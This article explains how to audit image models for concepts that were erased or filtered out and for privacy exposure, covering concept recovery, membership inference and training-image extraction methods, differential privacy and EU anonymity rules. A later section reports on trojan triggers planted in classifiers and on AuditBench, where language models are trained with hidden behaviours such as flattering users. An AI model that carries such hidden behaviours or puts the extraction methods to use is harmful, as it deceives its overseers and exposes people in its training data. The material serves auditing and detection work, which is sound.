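A generator may still be able to draw a concept when its internal activations are changed, even if every prompt for that concept fails. Shi, Wei and colleagues developed SAE-Audit to test this in generators after post-training erasure, as described in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026). SAE-Audit uses sparse autoencoders to find features related to the erased concept. The workflow has five stages, shown here for a generator from which a developer has erased cats.

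1. The auditor writes pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as a cat and a dog in the same street. The test keeps only the cases in which the original generator draws the cat and the edited one doesn't.
2. The auditor finds the layers where the original generator's activations differ most between the cat and dog prompts, and keeps the top three of 38.
3. The auditor trains a sparse autoencoder on each of those layers, using activations from the original generator only.
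4. In each layer, the auditor selects ten features that distinguished cats from dogs in the original generator but do so less in the edited one.
5. While the edited generator draws new scenes, the auditor adds the original generator's cat pattern for those features to its activations. As a control, the auditor does the same with randomly chosen features.

The researchers applied this to all 78 combinations of 13 concepts and six erasure methods. In 11 of them, too few cases passed the first stage, often because the edited generator still drew the concept without help. They counted a concept as recovered if a detector found it in more images than with random features, and the difference was both significant and at least 20 percentage points.

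By this standard, they recovered the concept in 40 of the remaining 67 combinations. The rate was much higher for everyday objects and nudity (26 of 28) than for artistic styles and copyrighted content (14 of 39). The total of 40 is favourable because the researchers tried two rules for choosing layers and counted a combination as a success if either rule worked on the same test scenes. Used alone, one rule succeeded in 22 combinations and the other in 37. Some results on test images also influenced the design, and the paper describes these experiments as exploratory.

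A new test on cats gives a better idea of how well the method works. The researchers fixed every setting in advance, then generated 48 images of new scenes. The detector found a cat in seven of them, or 15%, and in none with random features. In the earlier test of the same erasure method, the rate was 76%. Part of the drop occurred because the researchers kept every scene this time, including those in which the original generator had failed. The original drew a detectable cat in only 21 of the 48. Even so, a gain of 15 points would not have counted as recovery under the earlier rule.

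The detector's results don't always match what people would call a picture of the concept. Under one of the two layer rules, it found a bicycle in every test image for all five erasure methods tested. But the prompts were for a person with a bicycle, and the same detector found a person in only 1% of those images. Repeated pieces of bicycle frame had filled the rest of the picture. For cats, three people judged 20 images from the intervention and 20 from the random control. They recognised a cat in 12 of the intervention images and 2 of the control images, and judged that 10 and 1 of these, respectively, also matched the rest of the prompt.

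### Does the intervention supply the concept?

The pattern added in the last stage comes from a generator that could draw cats. If the edited generator then draws a cat, it may have retained information about cats, or the pattern may have supplied that information. A test with random features can't distinguish these two cases, because random features carry no information about cats.

In one test, Shi and colleagues added an earlier version of the cat pattern while the edited generator was responding to prompts for dogs and trucks.

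| Prompt | Cat found without the pattern | Cat found with random features | Cat found with the cat pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 29 of 40 |
| Truck | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

The pattern often produced a cat when no one had asked for one, so it clearly carries information about cats. The researchers accept this and say their audit measures how the edited generator responds to the pattern, not how much the generator has retained about cats.

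The auditor adds the same pattern at every position in the image, so the pattern doesn't specify where the ears or eyes should go. If the result is a complete cat sitting naturally in the scene, the edited generator must have supplied that arrangement. If the result is only a patch of fur, most of its resemblance to a cat may come from the pattern. But even a complete cat doesn't prove that the generator has retained anything specific to cats, because a generator that can draw dogs and foxes can already arrange two ears, two eyes and a nose.

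The photograph-only generator of Ren and colleagues shows how little outside information a model may need to acquire a concept. After further training on an average of about 22 paintings by an artist, it could imitate the artist's style. Human judges preferred its imitations 76.2% of the time over those that Stable Diffusion produced from the artist's name. The researchers also estimated which training images had most influenced some of the results. For pictures in the styles of Matisse and Lichtenstein, the five most influential were all photographs. Further training changes a network's weights, so it supplies more outside information than SAE-Audit does. But if a generator needs only a few examples to acquire a concept that was almost absent from its training, recovering a concept with outside help is weak evidence that the model had already learned it.

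#### Adapting the audit to a filtered generator

This objection is even more serious for a generator trained on filtered data, because it has no original version to compare with. The auditor has to train a second generator on the unfiltered data, using the same design and procedure, and then get the cat pattern from that generator's activations.

A pattern from the twin won't work directly in the filtered generator. In SAE-Audit, the edited generator is a slightly altered copy of the original, so a given channel responds to much the same features in both. In two generators trained separately, the channel that responds to fur in one may respond to sky in the other. The auditor could fit a linear map from the twin's activations to the filtered generator's, using images without cats, and use it to translate the pattern. To check the map, the auditor should first translate the pattern for a permitted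 concept, such as rabbits. If that pattern doesn't produce rabbits, a failure to produce cats isn't evidence that the filtered generator lacks the concept.

The auditor also needs a third generator that has almost certainly never trained on a picture of a cat, such as a generator trained on a smaller set of images checked by hand. This control tests whether the pattern supplies the concept. The results in the table are invented.

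| Generator | Pattern added | Images with a cat |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered | Random | 2% |
| Filtered | Cat, translated from the twin | 30% |
| Checked by hand | Cat, translated from the twin | 27% |

The cat pattern gains 28 points over random features, but at most about three of those points could come from cats that the filter missed, because the pattern works almost as well in a generator that has never trained on a cat. If the figure for that generator were 3% instead, most of the effect would have to come from something only the filtered generator had learned. That could be missed cats, but it could also be foxes or lynxes, so the hand-checked images should contain similar animals in about the same numbers as the filtered data.

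Three generators are too expensive for most audits, which should start with prompts. A prompt supplies far less information than a pattern taken from another model, so a picture generated from a prompt is stronger evidence about the generator itself.

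## What an audit shows about people in the training images

A generator that draws convincing faces after its developer filtered faces out of its training images has learned something about faces in general, but this doesn't show whether it can reveal anything about a particular person in those images. Auditors need other tests for that, because they can't find out by searching for units, training probes or prompting for a concept.

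### A concept and a person

A face unit responds to features that many faces share, such as two eyes above a mouth. Information about an individual consists of details that appear in photographs of that person and in few others. A model can contain either kind of information without the other.

| | Individuals exposed | Individuals not exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Face units present | A generator that draws faces well and also reproduces a photograph of a private person | An untrained network with face-selective units |
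| Face units absent | A generator that reproduces a training picture with a grey box over the face and a readable name badge | A classifier trained only on satellite pictures of clouds, if a search finds no face units |

Face units are not evidence of exposure, because they also appear in the untrained network, which has never processed a training image and so holds no information about who was in one.

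The absence of face units does not protect people either, as the name badge shows. Someone whose face is covered may still be identifiable from a race number listed in published results or from an unusual uniform. If the model was also trained on captions, it might repeat a caption containing the person's name and location.

Telling people apart is also a separate matter. The classifier that Xu and colleagues added to their face-deprived network learned people's identities from labelled photographs supplied later.

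### What the blurring of ImageNet was for

Yang and colleagues blurred the faces to protect the people in the published dataset, not to stop attackers from recovering images from a model. They say their main concern is that the work could give a false impression of guaranteed privacy. They also point out that faces are only one kind of private information, and ideally names and addresses would be hidden too.

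Hernandez and colleagues found 142 face channels in networks trained on the blurred images. They describe the aim as keeping information about individuals out of the models. How an auditor interprets these channels depends on which aim the auditor has in mind.

If the aim is to protect people in the published images, the face channels are irrelevant. The auditor should look for faces that the blurring missed and test whether anyone can recognise the people in the blurred pictures. If the aim is to keep individuals out of the models, the auditor has to measure exposure, which counting face channels doesn't do. The channels would be a partial failure only if the aim were for the model to learn nothing about faces.

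### Membership inference

Membership inference tries to determine whether a given image was in the training set. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, call this a milder breach of privacy than recovering the image itself. It can still do harm when the dataset is sensitive. For example, learning that someone's photograph was in a collection from a skin cancer clinic suggests that the person was a patient there.

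Most attacks use the fact that models tend to make smaller errors on images they trained on. For a classifier, the attacker can measure how little probability the model gives to the correct label. For a diffusion model, the attacker can add noise to the image and measure how badly the network estimates that noise. If the error is below some threshold, the attacker labels the image a member of the training set.

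How much an attacker can learn from a membership attack depends on the share of tested images that are members. For example, an attack might catch 10% of members and wrongly flag 1% of other images. If half of 10,000 tested images were members, it would flag 500 members and 50 others, so 91% of its flags would be right. If only 100 were members, it would flag 10 members and 99 others, and only 9% of its flags would be right. An auditor should therefore report both the share of members caught and the share of other images wrongly flagged, instead of a single accuracy figure.

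The auditor also needs non-members, which are images that were certainly not in the training set but otherwise resemble it. If all the non-members are more recent photographs, the attack may just be detecting newer cameras. The best non-members are a random sample that the developer set aside before training. Anyone with ImageNet can look up whether an image is in it, so membership inference reveals little there.

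### Extracting training images from generators

Extraction recovers a training image from the model. Nasr and colleagues count an image as extracted if the attack produces a picture almost identical to it, without receiving the image as input. They usually measure the difference between two pictures a and b as

ℓ(a, b) = √(Σ (a_i − b_i)² / d)

where the pixel values run from 0 to 1 and d is the number of values. When they gave Stable Diffusion the name "Ann Graham Lotz", it produced a picture that differed from a training photograph of her by only 0.031, or about 8 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255.

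Their attack on Stable Diffusion began with the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training images, because duplicates are much more likely to be memorised. They generated 500 pictures for each caption, 175 million in total. Each picture starts from different random noise, so pictures for the same caption should differ. If at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, they flagged those pictures as probable copies of a training image. Many pictures looked alike only because they had the same grey background, so the researchers divided each picture into 16 tiles and compared two pictures by the pair of matching tiles that differed most.

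With this approach they extracted over a hundred near-identical copies of training images from Stable Diffusion and another generator, Imagen, including photographs of identifiable people. A tiny share of the captions they tried produced such copies. Most photographs of private people appear online only once or a few times, so these results are weak evidence of how often a generator would reproduce one.

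Most of the paper's headline total of over a thousand images probably comes from models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) puts the CIFAR-10 number at 1,280. The survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) attributes the whole total to text-to-image models, which overstates the evidence about generators like Stable Diffusion.

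Counting only near-copies also misses some ways a model can expose a person. When prompted for a photograph of Barack Obama, Stable Diffusion drew a recognisable picture of him that was at least 0.3 away from every training image, so Nasr and colleagues do not count it as extraction. A model can learn a person with thousands of photographs online much as it learns any other concept. The researchers accept that new pictures of a recognisable person could also harm that person's privacy.

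#### Later attacks

Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, matched the results of the earlier attack while running the network far fewer times. He also found what he calls template verbatims, in which a generator reproduces a training image largely intact. These copies are harder to detect because the auditor has to find the original and mask part of the image before comparing them. Some newer generators still produced them even though their developers had removed duplicates from the training data.

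Template copies are a particular concern when the developer has blurred or covered faces. A generator might reproduce someone's clothes and living room but draw a new face. A comparison of whole images could miss this copy, so the auditor should also compare the images with the face area masked.

Some generators take no prompt, which makes them harder to attack. Nasr and colleagues had extracted the 1,280 CIFAR-10 images from such generators. *Responsible Diffusion* describes a later method called SIDE, which trains a classifier on the model's own output and uses it to steer generation in place of a prompt. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* notes that earlier attacks relied on outside information, such as captions, access to the training set, or several models trained on different parts of the data. An auditor who has the developer's cooperation should use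 all of this information, because a failed attack is better evidence of safety when the attacker had the captions and the training set.

Auditors can also use canaries, which are artificial images that the developer adds to the training set so the auditor can later test whether the model leaks them. *Responsible Diffusion* warns that canaries may underestimate leakage in models that leak little, so a good result on canaries doesn't show that real photographs are safe.

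### Matching faces to names

Some models learn from captions that name people. *Does CLIP Know My Face?* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2022) introduced a test for whether a particular person was in such a model's training data. The auditor gives the model several photographs of the person and checks whether it matches them to the correct name rather than to other candidate names. The paper reports that the test identified people in CLIP's training data with very high accuracy.

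The test can use photographs that the model didn't train on. This makes it useful to someone who wants to know whether a developer used any pictures of them, but it can't show which ones.

The choice of candidate names strongly affects the test's results. With 1,000 names, a model that guessed at random would be right 0.1% of the time. But if only 20 of the names are common among people of the person's apparent gender and background, a model that had learned these associations would be right 5% of the time. The auditor should choose equally plausible alternatives and run the same test on people who were certainly not in the training data.

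If the developer blurred the faces, the auditor should run the test twice, once with clear photographs and once with blurred ones. A match on clear photographs could come from faces the blurring missed. In CommonPool, blurring missed faces in an estimated 100 million or more images. A match on blurred photographs would suggest the model recognises the person's hair, build or clothing. The test doesn't apply to an ordinary ImageNet classifier, which wasn't trained on people's names.

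### The déjà vu test

If a training photograph shows a black swan on a lake, a self-supervised model that learns by matching crops may link a patch of the water to the swan by giving both similar lists of numbers. In *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023) tested whether such a link is a memory of one photograph or a general association between water and water birds.

Their test has four steps.

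1. Divide the ImageNet training images into three sets, A, B and X, with no images in common. Train one model on A and another on B, using the same procedure.
2. Take an image from A and cut out the largest piece of background that doesn't overlap the box around the labelled object.
3. Give this piece to model A and find the images in X with the most similar lists of numbers. The most common class among them is model A's guess about the missing object.
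4. Repeat the third step with model B, which never trained on that image.

Model B's results show how often general associations are enough to guess correctly. A piece of a basketball court makes a ball likely, so both models will often guess correctly. If only model A guesses correctly, it may have memorised the image. The table shows invented results for 1,000 images from set A.

| Model A | Model B | Images | Likely explanation |
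|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 250 | General association |
| Right | Wrong | 160 | Memory or luck |
| Wrong | Right | 45 | Luck |
| Wrong | Wrong | 545 | The background reveals too little |

Model A gets 410 images right and model B gets 295. Both get the same 250 right, which leaves 160 that only model A gets right and 45 that only model B does. The two models should be right by luck equally often, so about 115 images (160 − 45) were recovered only because model A had trained on them. The number of memorised images could be higher, since model A may also have memorised some of the 250.

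In the real experiment, Meehan and colleagues concentrated on the training method VICReg. After 1,000 passes through the data, model A alone was right for more than 15% of its training images, and model B alone for less than 5% of those images. They conclude that model A had memorised at least 10% of its training set. Of the 1% of guesses that model A was most confident about, nearly 95% were right, so an attacker could tell which guesses to trust.

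They also compared the two models' accuracy on the 20% of images where each was most confident, and called the difference the déjà vu score. With 300,000 training images, the score rose from under 10 points after 250 passes to over 30 after 1,000. It was about the same with 500,000 images as with 100,000, so more data didn't reduce memorisation. The usual check for overfitting, the gap between a linear probe's accuracy on training and test images, didn't reveal the memorisation. That gap shrank with more passes or more images.

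The training method made a large difference. The self-supervised methods VICReg and Barlow Twins both scored above 30 points. A classifier trained with labels scored 8.9, lower than every self-supervised method except BYOL. Yang and colleagues also trained their classifiers with labels, and for only 90 passes over the data, so those classifiers may have memorised less, though a low score doesn't rule out memorisation.

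Meehan and colleagues used the version of ImageNet with blurred faces, so their experiment shows that a model can memorise individual training images even when faces are blurred. They mostly recovered the class of an object, not a person's identity, but some of the details were very specific. For several photographs of badgers, the model's closest matches were all of the correct species, European or American, although ImageNet puts both in one class.

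To adapt the test to people, an auditor could draw the boxes around people instead of labelled objects. The auditor might then guess that the person in the missing area wore a military uniform or used a wheelchair. An attacker would need part of the original photograph to learn this, and Meehan and colleagues acknowledge that an exact piece of a training image is hard to find. Their test therefore measures memorisation better than it simulates a likely attack.

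The auditor should test the part of the model that the developer will release. Developers often discard the last few layers of a self-supervised model after training, and the score for VICReg was much lower without them. Even then, Meehan and colleagues could reconstruct some training images. The test requires two new models trained on separate data, so it measures how much a training procedure tends to memorise, not exactly what a finished model contains.

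### Differential privacy

The tests above can show that a model exposes someone, but failed attacks don't prove that it exposes no one. Differential privacy instead provides a mathematically guaranteed limit on how much any one training image can affect the result.

Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one image. The procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models,

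P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The smaller ε is, the closer the two probabilities have to be. Including the image can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 1.1 when ε = 0.1, and at most about 2.7 when ε = 1. The second number, δ, allows for a small additional difference and should be close to zero.

The definition directly limits membership inference. Let S be all the models for which an attacker would say that a given image was in the training set. The inequality then becomes

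true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

A claim that a model "has differential privacy" means little without the value of ε. If the attacker wrongly flags 1% of non-members and δ is negligible, ε = 1 means that the attack can correctly identify at most 2.7% of members. With ε = 8, the upper limit is about 3,000%, so the inequality gives no protection at that false positive rate.

#### Why such a model can still learn what a face is

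Developers often achieve differential privacy by limiting how much each image can change the weights in a training step, then adding random noise to the total. Suppose no image can push a weight by more than 1 unit, and the noise has a standard deviation of 100. If 10,000 images with faces all push the weight in the same direction, their total is 10,000, which is 100 times the typical noise. Removing one photograph lowers the total to 9,999, and the noise hides the difference. The network can therefore learn what the 10,000 faces have in common while revealing very little about any one of them. The small effects of one image add up over many steps, so the developer has to calculate ε for all of training.

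For the same reason, finding face units doesn't refute a claim of differential privacy. Let S be the set of trained models that contain face units. If training produces face units 99% of the time whether or not a particular photograph is included, the inequality holds for this S even when ε and δ are both zero. To refute the claim, an auditor would have to find an outcome whose probability changes by more than ε and δ allow when one photograph is added or removed. For example, a generator might often reproduce the photograph when it is in the training data and almost never otherwise.

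Protection weakens as the group of images grows. When δ is zero, the factor for k images is e^(kε), so removing 20 images at ε = 0.5 could change the probability of an outcome by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. If a person appears in 20 photographs, a guarantee for each photograph may protect that person very little. Developers can instead define D and D′ as differing in all of one person's images, which gives stronger protection but usually requires more noise. For the roughly 243,000 ImageNet images with faces, the factor is so large that the guarantee places no practical limit on what the model can learn about faces.

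Neither blurring nor ordinary training provides this kind of guarantee. Nasr and colleagues concluded in 2023 that existing techniques for protecting privacy in diffusion models reduced image quality too much for the protection they gave.

### When European regulators treat a model as anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people but not to anonymous information. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) works to keep national regulators' application of the law consistent. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets out when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. Two likelihoods must both be insignificant for every person whose data went into the training:

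- that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model
- that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, whether or not they intended to.

Regulators have to consider all the means the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. These depend on cost, time, the available technology, and what other information an attacker could get. A public model may need to withstand more kinds of attack than one that only a company's employees can use.

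Exposure is the only one of the four claims an audit may make that directly addresses this test. A response to faces, or a probe that can read whether a face is present, doesn't show that anyone could recover data about a person in the training set. The opinion notes that models trained on personal data are often designed to draw conclusions about people other than those in the training data. A company that uses a model to recognise its customers processes their data, but whether the model contains data about the people it was trained on is a separate question.

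Removing faces can still help a developer's case. The opinion lists factors regulators may consider, including whether the developer filtered out irrelevant personal data before training, whether it used differential privacy, and how the model performed in tests. These include tests for membership inference and for whether training data can be reproduced or reconstructed. None of these factors is conclusive, and resisting a known attack is evidence only about that attack. Developers must also document their measures. If a regulator can't confirm from the documents that the measures were effective, it may find that the developer has failed to show compliance.

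#### The 2026 draft guidelines

The opinion relied on 2014 criteria for anonymous data. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted as a draft in July, updates those criteria. The EDPB is accepting comments until 30 October 2026, so the final version may differ. The law firm Hunton explains the draft's three criteria in *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous Data, Web Scraping, and Blockchain* (2026).

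| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| No record isolation | No unique combination of details belongs to a single person |
| No linkage | Nobody could reasonably connect a person's record to another record about them elsewhere |
| No inference | Nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion from the data |

Data that meet all three criteria are anonymous. Data that fail one may still be anonymous, but need further analysis. The 2024 opinion notes that models don't usually contain separate records that someone could isolate or link, so the third criterion is probably the most important for a classifier. A generator that reproduces a photograph could fail the first two as well, because the photograph is a record of a person.

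One factor in the guidelines for judging an attack is whether its result is precise and reliable enough to single someone out and treat them differently. A face unit provides no information about any individual in the training set, but a reliable guess that a particular person in a training photograph used a wheelchair might well meet that standard.

The draft also makes anonymity depend on who holds the data. Suppose a hospital trains a generator on photographs of its patients with their faces covered, and the generator reproduces one patient's distinctive tattoo. Hospital staff could match the tattoo to the patient's file. An outside company that received the model might have no realistic way to identify the patient, so the same model could contain personal data for the hospital and be anonymous for the company. But if the hospital published the model, the assessment would have to cover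 everyone who could download it, including people who know the patient.

The European Commission proposed writing a similar rule into the GDPR in November 2025. According to Mondaq's *EDPB Guidelines On Anonymisation* (2026), the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, has reportedly dropped the change from its version of the text. The article emphasises that the draft guidelines require the likelihood of identification to be insignificant in practice, not zero. It adds that the EDPB expects AI to make identification cheaper and faster, so a model that counts as anonymous now may not count as anonymous later.

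## Estimating what the audit missed and reporting the result

If an auditor finds a unit that responds selectively to faces and confirms this on new images, then the network represents faces, no matter how many other units the search missed. A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret, because the network may have no face units or the search may have missed them all. When Shi and colleagues added an erased concept's pattern to a generator and the concept did not come back, they concluded only that this pattern had failed at the strengths they tried.

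The meaning of a negative result depends on the search's recall, the share of face units it finds. If the recall is r and the search misses each unit independently, the chance that it misses all k face units is (1 − r)^k. At a recall of 80%, the search would miss both of two face units only 4% of the time, so finding nothing is good evidence that the network has at most one. At a recall of 20%, it would miss all of 13 face units more than 5% of the time.

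### Running the search where the answer is known

To measure recall, the auditor needs a positive control, a network known to contain face units. The comparison network trained on data that included faces is the obvious choice. The auditor first runs the full set of selectivity tests on every channel in that network to find which ones respond to faces. This is slow, but it only has to be done on one network. The auditor then runs the faster search on the same network and counts how many of the known face channels it finds.

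Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full tests identify 50 face channels in the control network and the search finds 40 of them, a recall of 80%. The same search finds 12 face channels in the audited network. If its recall is the same there, the audited network has about 12/0.8 = 15 face channels, so the search missed about three. Because the recall is estimated from only 50 channels, its 95% confidence interval runs from 67% to 89%, which puts the total between about 13 and 18.

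The bigger risk is that recall is lower in the audited network, because its face channels may be weaker, like those in the network Xu and colleagues trained without faces. The auditor should therefore calculate recall separately for strong and weak channels, as in this breakdown of the invented 50.

| Face channels in the control network | Known | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly selective | 40 | 36 | 90% |
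| Weakly selective | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| All | 50 | 40 | 80% |

If all the face channels in the audited network are weak, the right recall to use is 40%, and the 12 channels the search found give an estimated total of 30, twice the first estimate. This recall is imprecise because it was measured on only ten weak channels, and its confidence interval runs from 17% to 69%. Networks trained with most of their faces blurred should provide more weak channels.

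The auditor can also check for misses in the audited network itself. Suppose the search rejected 2,000 channels. If the auditor runs the full tests on a random 200 of these and finds one face channel, the search probably missed about ten. If the auditor finds none, the search could still have missed up to 30, by the rule of three. This check is imprecise, but it doesn't depend on recall being the same in two networks.

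A negative control shows how often the search finds things that aren't there. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses both kinds of control, with a perfect autoencoder built from known features and three deliberately damaged ones, including one with its feature patterns shuffled. An auditor can similarly shuffle a network's activations among the test images and repeat the search, and any face channels it then finds are false matches.

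*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* doesn't measure the recall of its search for face channels, but it warns that MILAN's descriptions are partial and potentially noisy.

### Planting a feature on purpose

A researcher who plants a feature in a network knows it is there without testing every channel. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in an ImageNet classifier to compare interpretability tools. A trojan is a hidden association that makes a network give a particular wrong answer when a trigger appears in the image.

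| Type of trigger | Example | Images altered or relabelled | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the image | A smiley emoji makes the answer "bullfrog" | 1 in 3,000 | 92–98% |
| Style of the whole image | An elephant-skin texture makes the answer "ice cream" | 1 in 3,000 | 82–100% |
| Object already in the image | A fork makes the answer "cicada" | About 1 in 1,500 | 31–43% |

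They first tested 16 methods that highlight the parts of an image that led to the network's answer. Even on images that contained a trigger patch, most of these methods struggled to outperform a simple edge detector at locating the patch.

They then tested nine methods that create pictures of what triggers an answer. For each method, 100 people looked at the pictures and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would give 12.5%. Another 100 people saw the pictures from all nine methods. The best result was 49% correct. If everyone who didn't recognise the trigger guessed at random, only about 42% recognised it. None of the methods worked for the style triggers.

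Searching unit by unit may miss a trigger. Pictures of the ten inner units that contributed most to the wrong answer were less helpful than pictures of the output unit for that answer. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network recognised a trigger through a pattern across several units, and that individual units often showed irrelevant content.

A competition the following year produced better tools. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report a new record on the same 12 trojans, although style triggers remained hard to identify. Of the five entries that also tried to identify four secret triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), two identified all four, two identified three, and one identified only the spoon. Four is a small sample, since a tool that finds only half of such triggers would still find all four about 6%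 of the time.

#### Planted-feature tests in 2026

Several recent tests of this kind use language models. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user. An automated investigator built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then had ten guesses at each model's behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. A stronger investigator might do better.

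The result depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in over 80% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The same tool helped much less on models trained on example conversations. An auditor of a vision model should therefore plant the test feature the way the removed concept might have entered, for example by leaving a few thousand clear faces in the training images. A bright patch with its own label would probably be much easier to find than those faces.

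The control network should also have the same design as the audited one. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, summarise a multi-year US intelligence research programme on detecting trojans. Methods that worked on image models often failed on language models. Searching a network's weights for statistical anomalies worked best on small networks when a reference set was available, and much less well on large networks.

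Researchers differ on how much a failure in these tests means. Casper and colleagues are cautious because their results could depend on the 12 trojans they chose and the design of their survey. *Pando* (2026), which plants decision rules in language models, gives failures more weight, arguing that a method that fails in a simplified setting is unlikely to succeed in a real audit. *Pando*'s view seems safer for an audit of a removed concept, because planting tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the answer. Recall on planted features is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

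### Comparing the results of two tools

If no control network is available, the auditor can search the audited network with two different tools and check how much their findings overlap. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, by catching and marking some animals, then counting how many in a second catch are already marked.

Suppose tool A finds 40 face channels, tool B finds 30, and 20 are on both lists (all invented numbers). Tool B found half of the 40 channels that tool A found. If it also finds half of all the face channels in the network, its 30 are half of the total, which must be about 60. In general,

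estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both = (40 × 30) / 20 = 60

Together the tools found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different channels, so they missed about ten. A standard formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 50 to 70 for the total.

The auditor should discard false matches before calculating the estimate, because two tools rarely make the same false match. If eight of tool A's channels and six of tool B's were false matches, with none in common, the correct estimate would be (32 × 24) / 20, or about 38. Including the false matches would have inflated it by more than half.

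#### When the tools are not independent

The calculation assumes that a channel found by tool A is no more likely than any other to be found by tool B. The same assumption can fail when epidemiologists estimate the number of disease cases from two registers. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* points out that the hospital doctors who code a diagnosis are often also responsible for notifying the other registers. The same cases then tend to appear in both registers, which makes the estimated total too low.

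Two labelling tools that use only a unit's strongest exemplars are likely to have this problem, because both will miss face channels that respond slightly more to something else. Suppose the network in the example has another 40 face channels that are too weak for either tool to detect. The two lists and the estimate of 60 stay the same, but the true total is 100.

The estimate can also be too high. If one tool is better at finding channels for small faces and the other at finding channels for large ones, fewer channels will appear on both lists. An overlap of only ten would give an estimate of 120, which could be far above the true number.

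With only two tools, the auditor can't check the assumption. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* notes that neither independence nor an equal chance of finding every case can be tested directly, and the French review recommends at least three sources. With a third tool, the auditor can take the channels that tool found and check whether tool B found a larger share of those tool A also found than of those tool A missed. Channels that all three tools miss would still go undetected.

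It is best to combine tools that fail for different reasons, such as a captioning tool that uses the strongest exemplars and a correlation with face boxes over all the test images. Even then, it is safer to treat the result as a rough minimum, because strong face channels are easier for almost any tool to find.

### What recall doesn't cover

Recall applies only to the layers that the auditor searched. If the auditor searched a random quarter of a network's channels, multiplying the result by four gives a reasonable estimate for the whole network. Results from a search of only the last layer can't be extended to the other layers this way, because early and late layers respond to different things.

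The choice of test images can also make an audit miss a concept. The faces that CommonPool's automatic blurring missed tended to be younger and in darker images, so a test set of well-lit adult portraits could miss the units that respond to those faces. If the auditor measures recall on the same portraits, it will look high despite the missed units. The test set should therefore include the kinds of faces that the removal was most likely to miss.

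A search of single units can also miss a concept that the network spreads across many of them. Researchers had already closely examined the curve-detecting units in InceptionV1, an image classifier. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used a sparse autoencoder to find additional curve detectors that filled gaps in the known set and weren't apparent from individual units.

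Autoencoders also miss some content, especially rare content. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. The most common features appeared about once in 16 samples and the rarest about once in 300,000. All four designs accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%, nearly all of them common ones. A dictionary is therefore likely to lack a face feature if few of the autoencoder's training images show clear faces.

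Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, found that the number of features allowed to be active at once creates a trade-off between precision and recall. The auditor should therefore measure recall with the same setting used in the audit.

Retraining the dictionary with a different random seed can change it substantially. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) reports that, in vision models, a second run may keep only about half the concepts. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the features that changed between runs usually had little effect individually, and that combining the distinct features from several runs produced a more stable dictionary. An auditor should do at least a few runs before concluding that there is no face feature.

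Even a good dictionary may divide a concept among several features. One feature might respond to faces in profile and another to faces turned slightly towards the camera. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) argues that such features make sense only together, and that inspecting them one at a time can miss the concept or suggest a false one. A probe on the whole layer is a useful check.

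Someone who can change a network's weights can make visualisations of its units misleading, so an auditor who doesn't trust the developer shouldn't rely on visualisations alone.

### What the report should contain

A reader needs enough detail to judge the result and to repeat the audit.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Removal claim | How the developer defined the concept, and whether it blurred, covered or deleted it or trained against it |
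| What remained in the data | How many training images the auditor inspected, how the auditor chose them, and the upper bound on missed images |
| Test images | Their source and number, how many show the concept, and which similar content they include |
| Unit | Whether it is a channel, a single position, a direction or an autoencoder feature, and which layers the auditor searched |
| Comparison networks | Every known difference from the audited network, including the training procedure |
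| Statistical tests | The selectivity formula, the threshold, the number of tests and the correction for multiple tests |
| Recall | The number of known units, the share found, and how strong they were compared with those in the audited network |
| Retrained copies | How many there were, and the range of results |
| Claim | Response, readability, use or exposure, and the test that supports it |

Auditors often can't retrain a developer's model. They can report what they found in it, but they shouldn't generalise about the removal method, because another copy trained on the same data might give a different result. They should also report every search they ran. If an auditor tries five settings and reports only the one that found the fewest face units, readers will underestimate how many there are.

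### A model report

The following report describes an invented audit. The sentences in bold are conclusions an auditor might be tempted to add, but the evidence doesn't support them.

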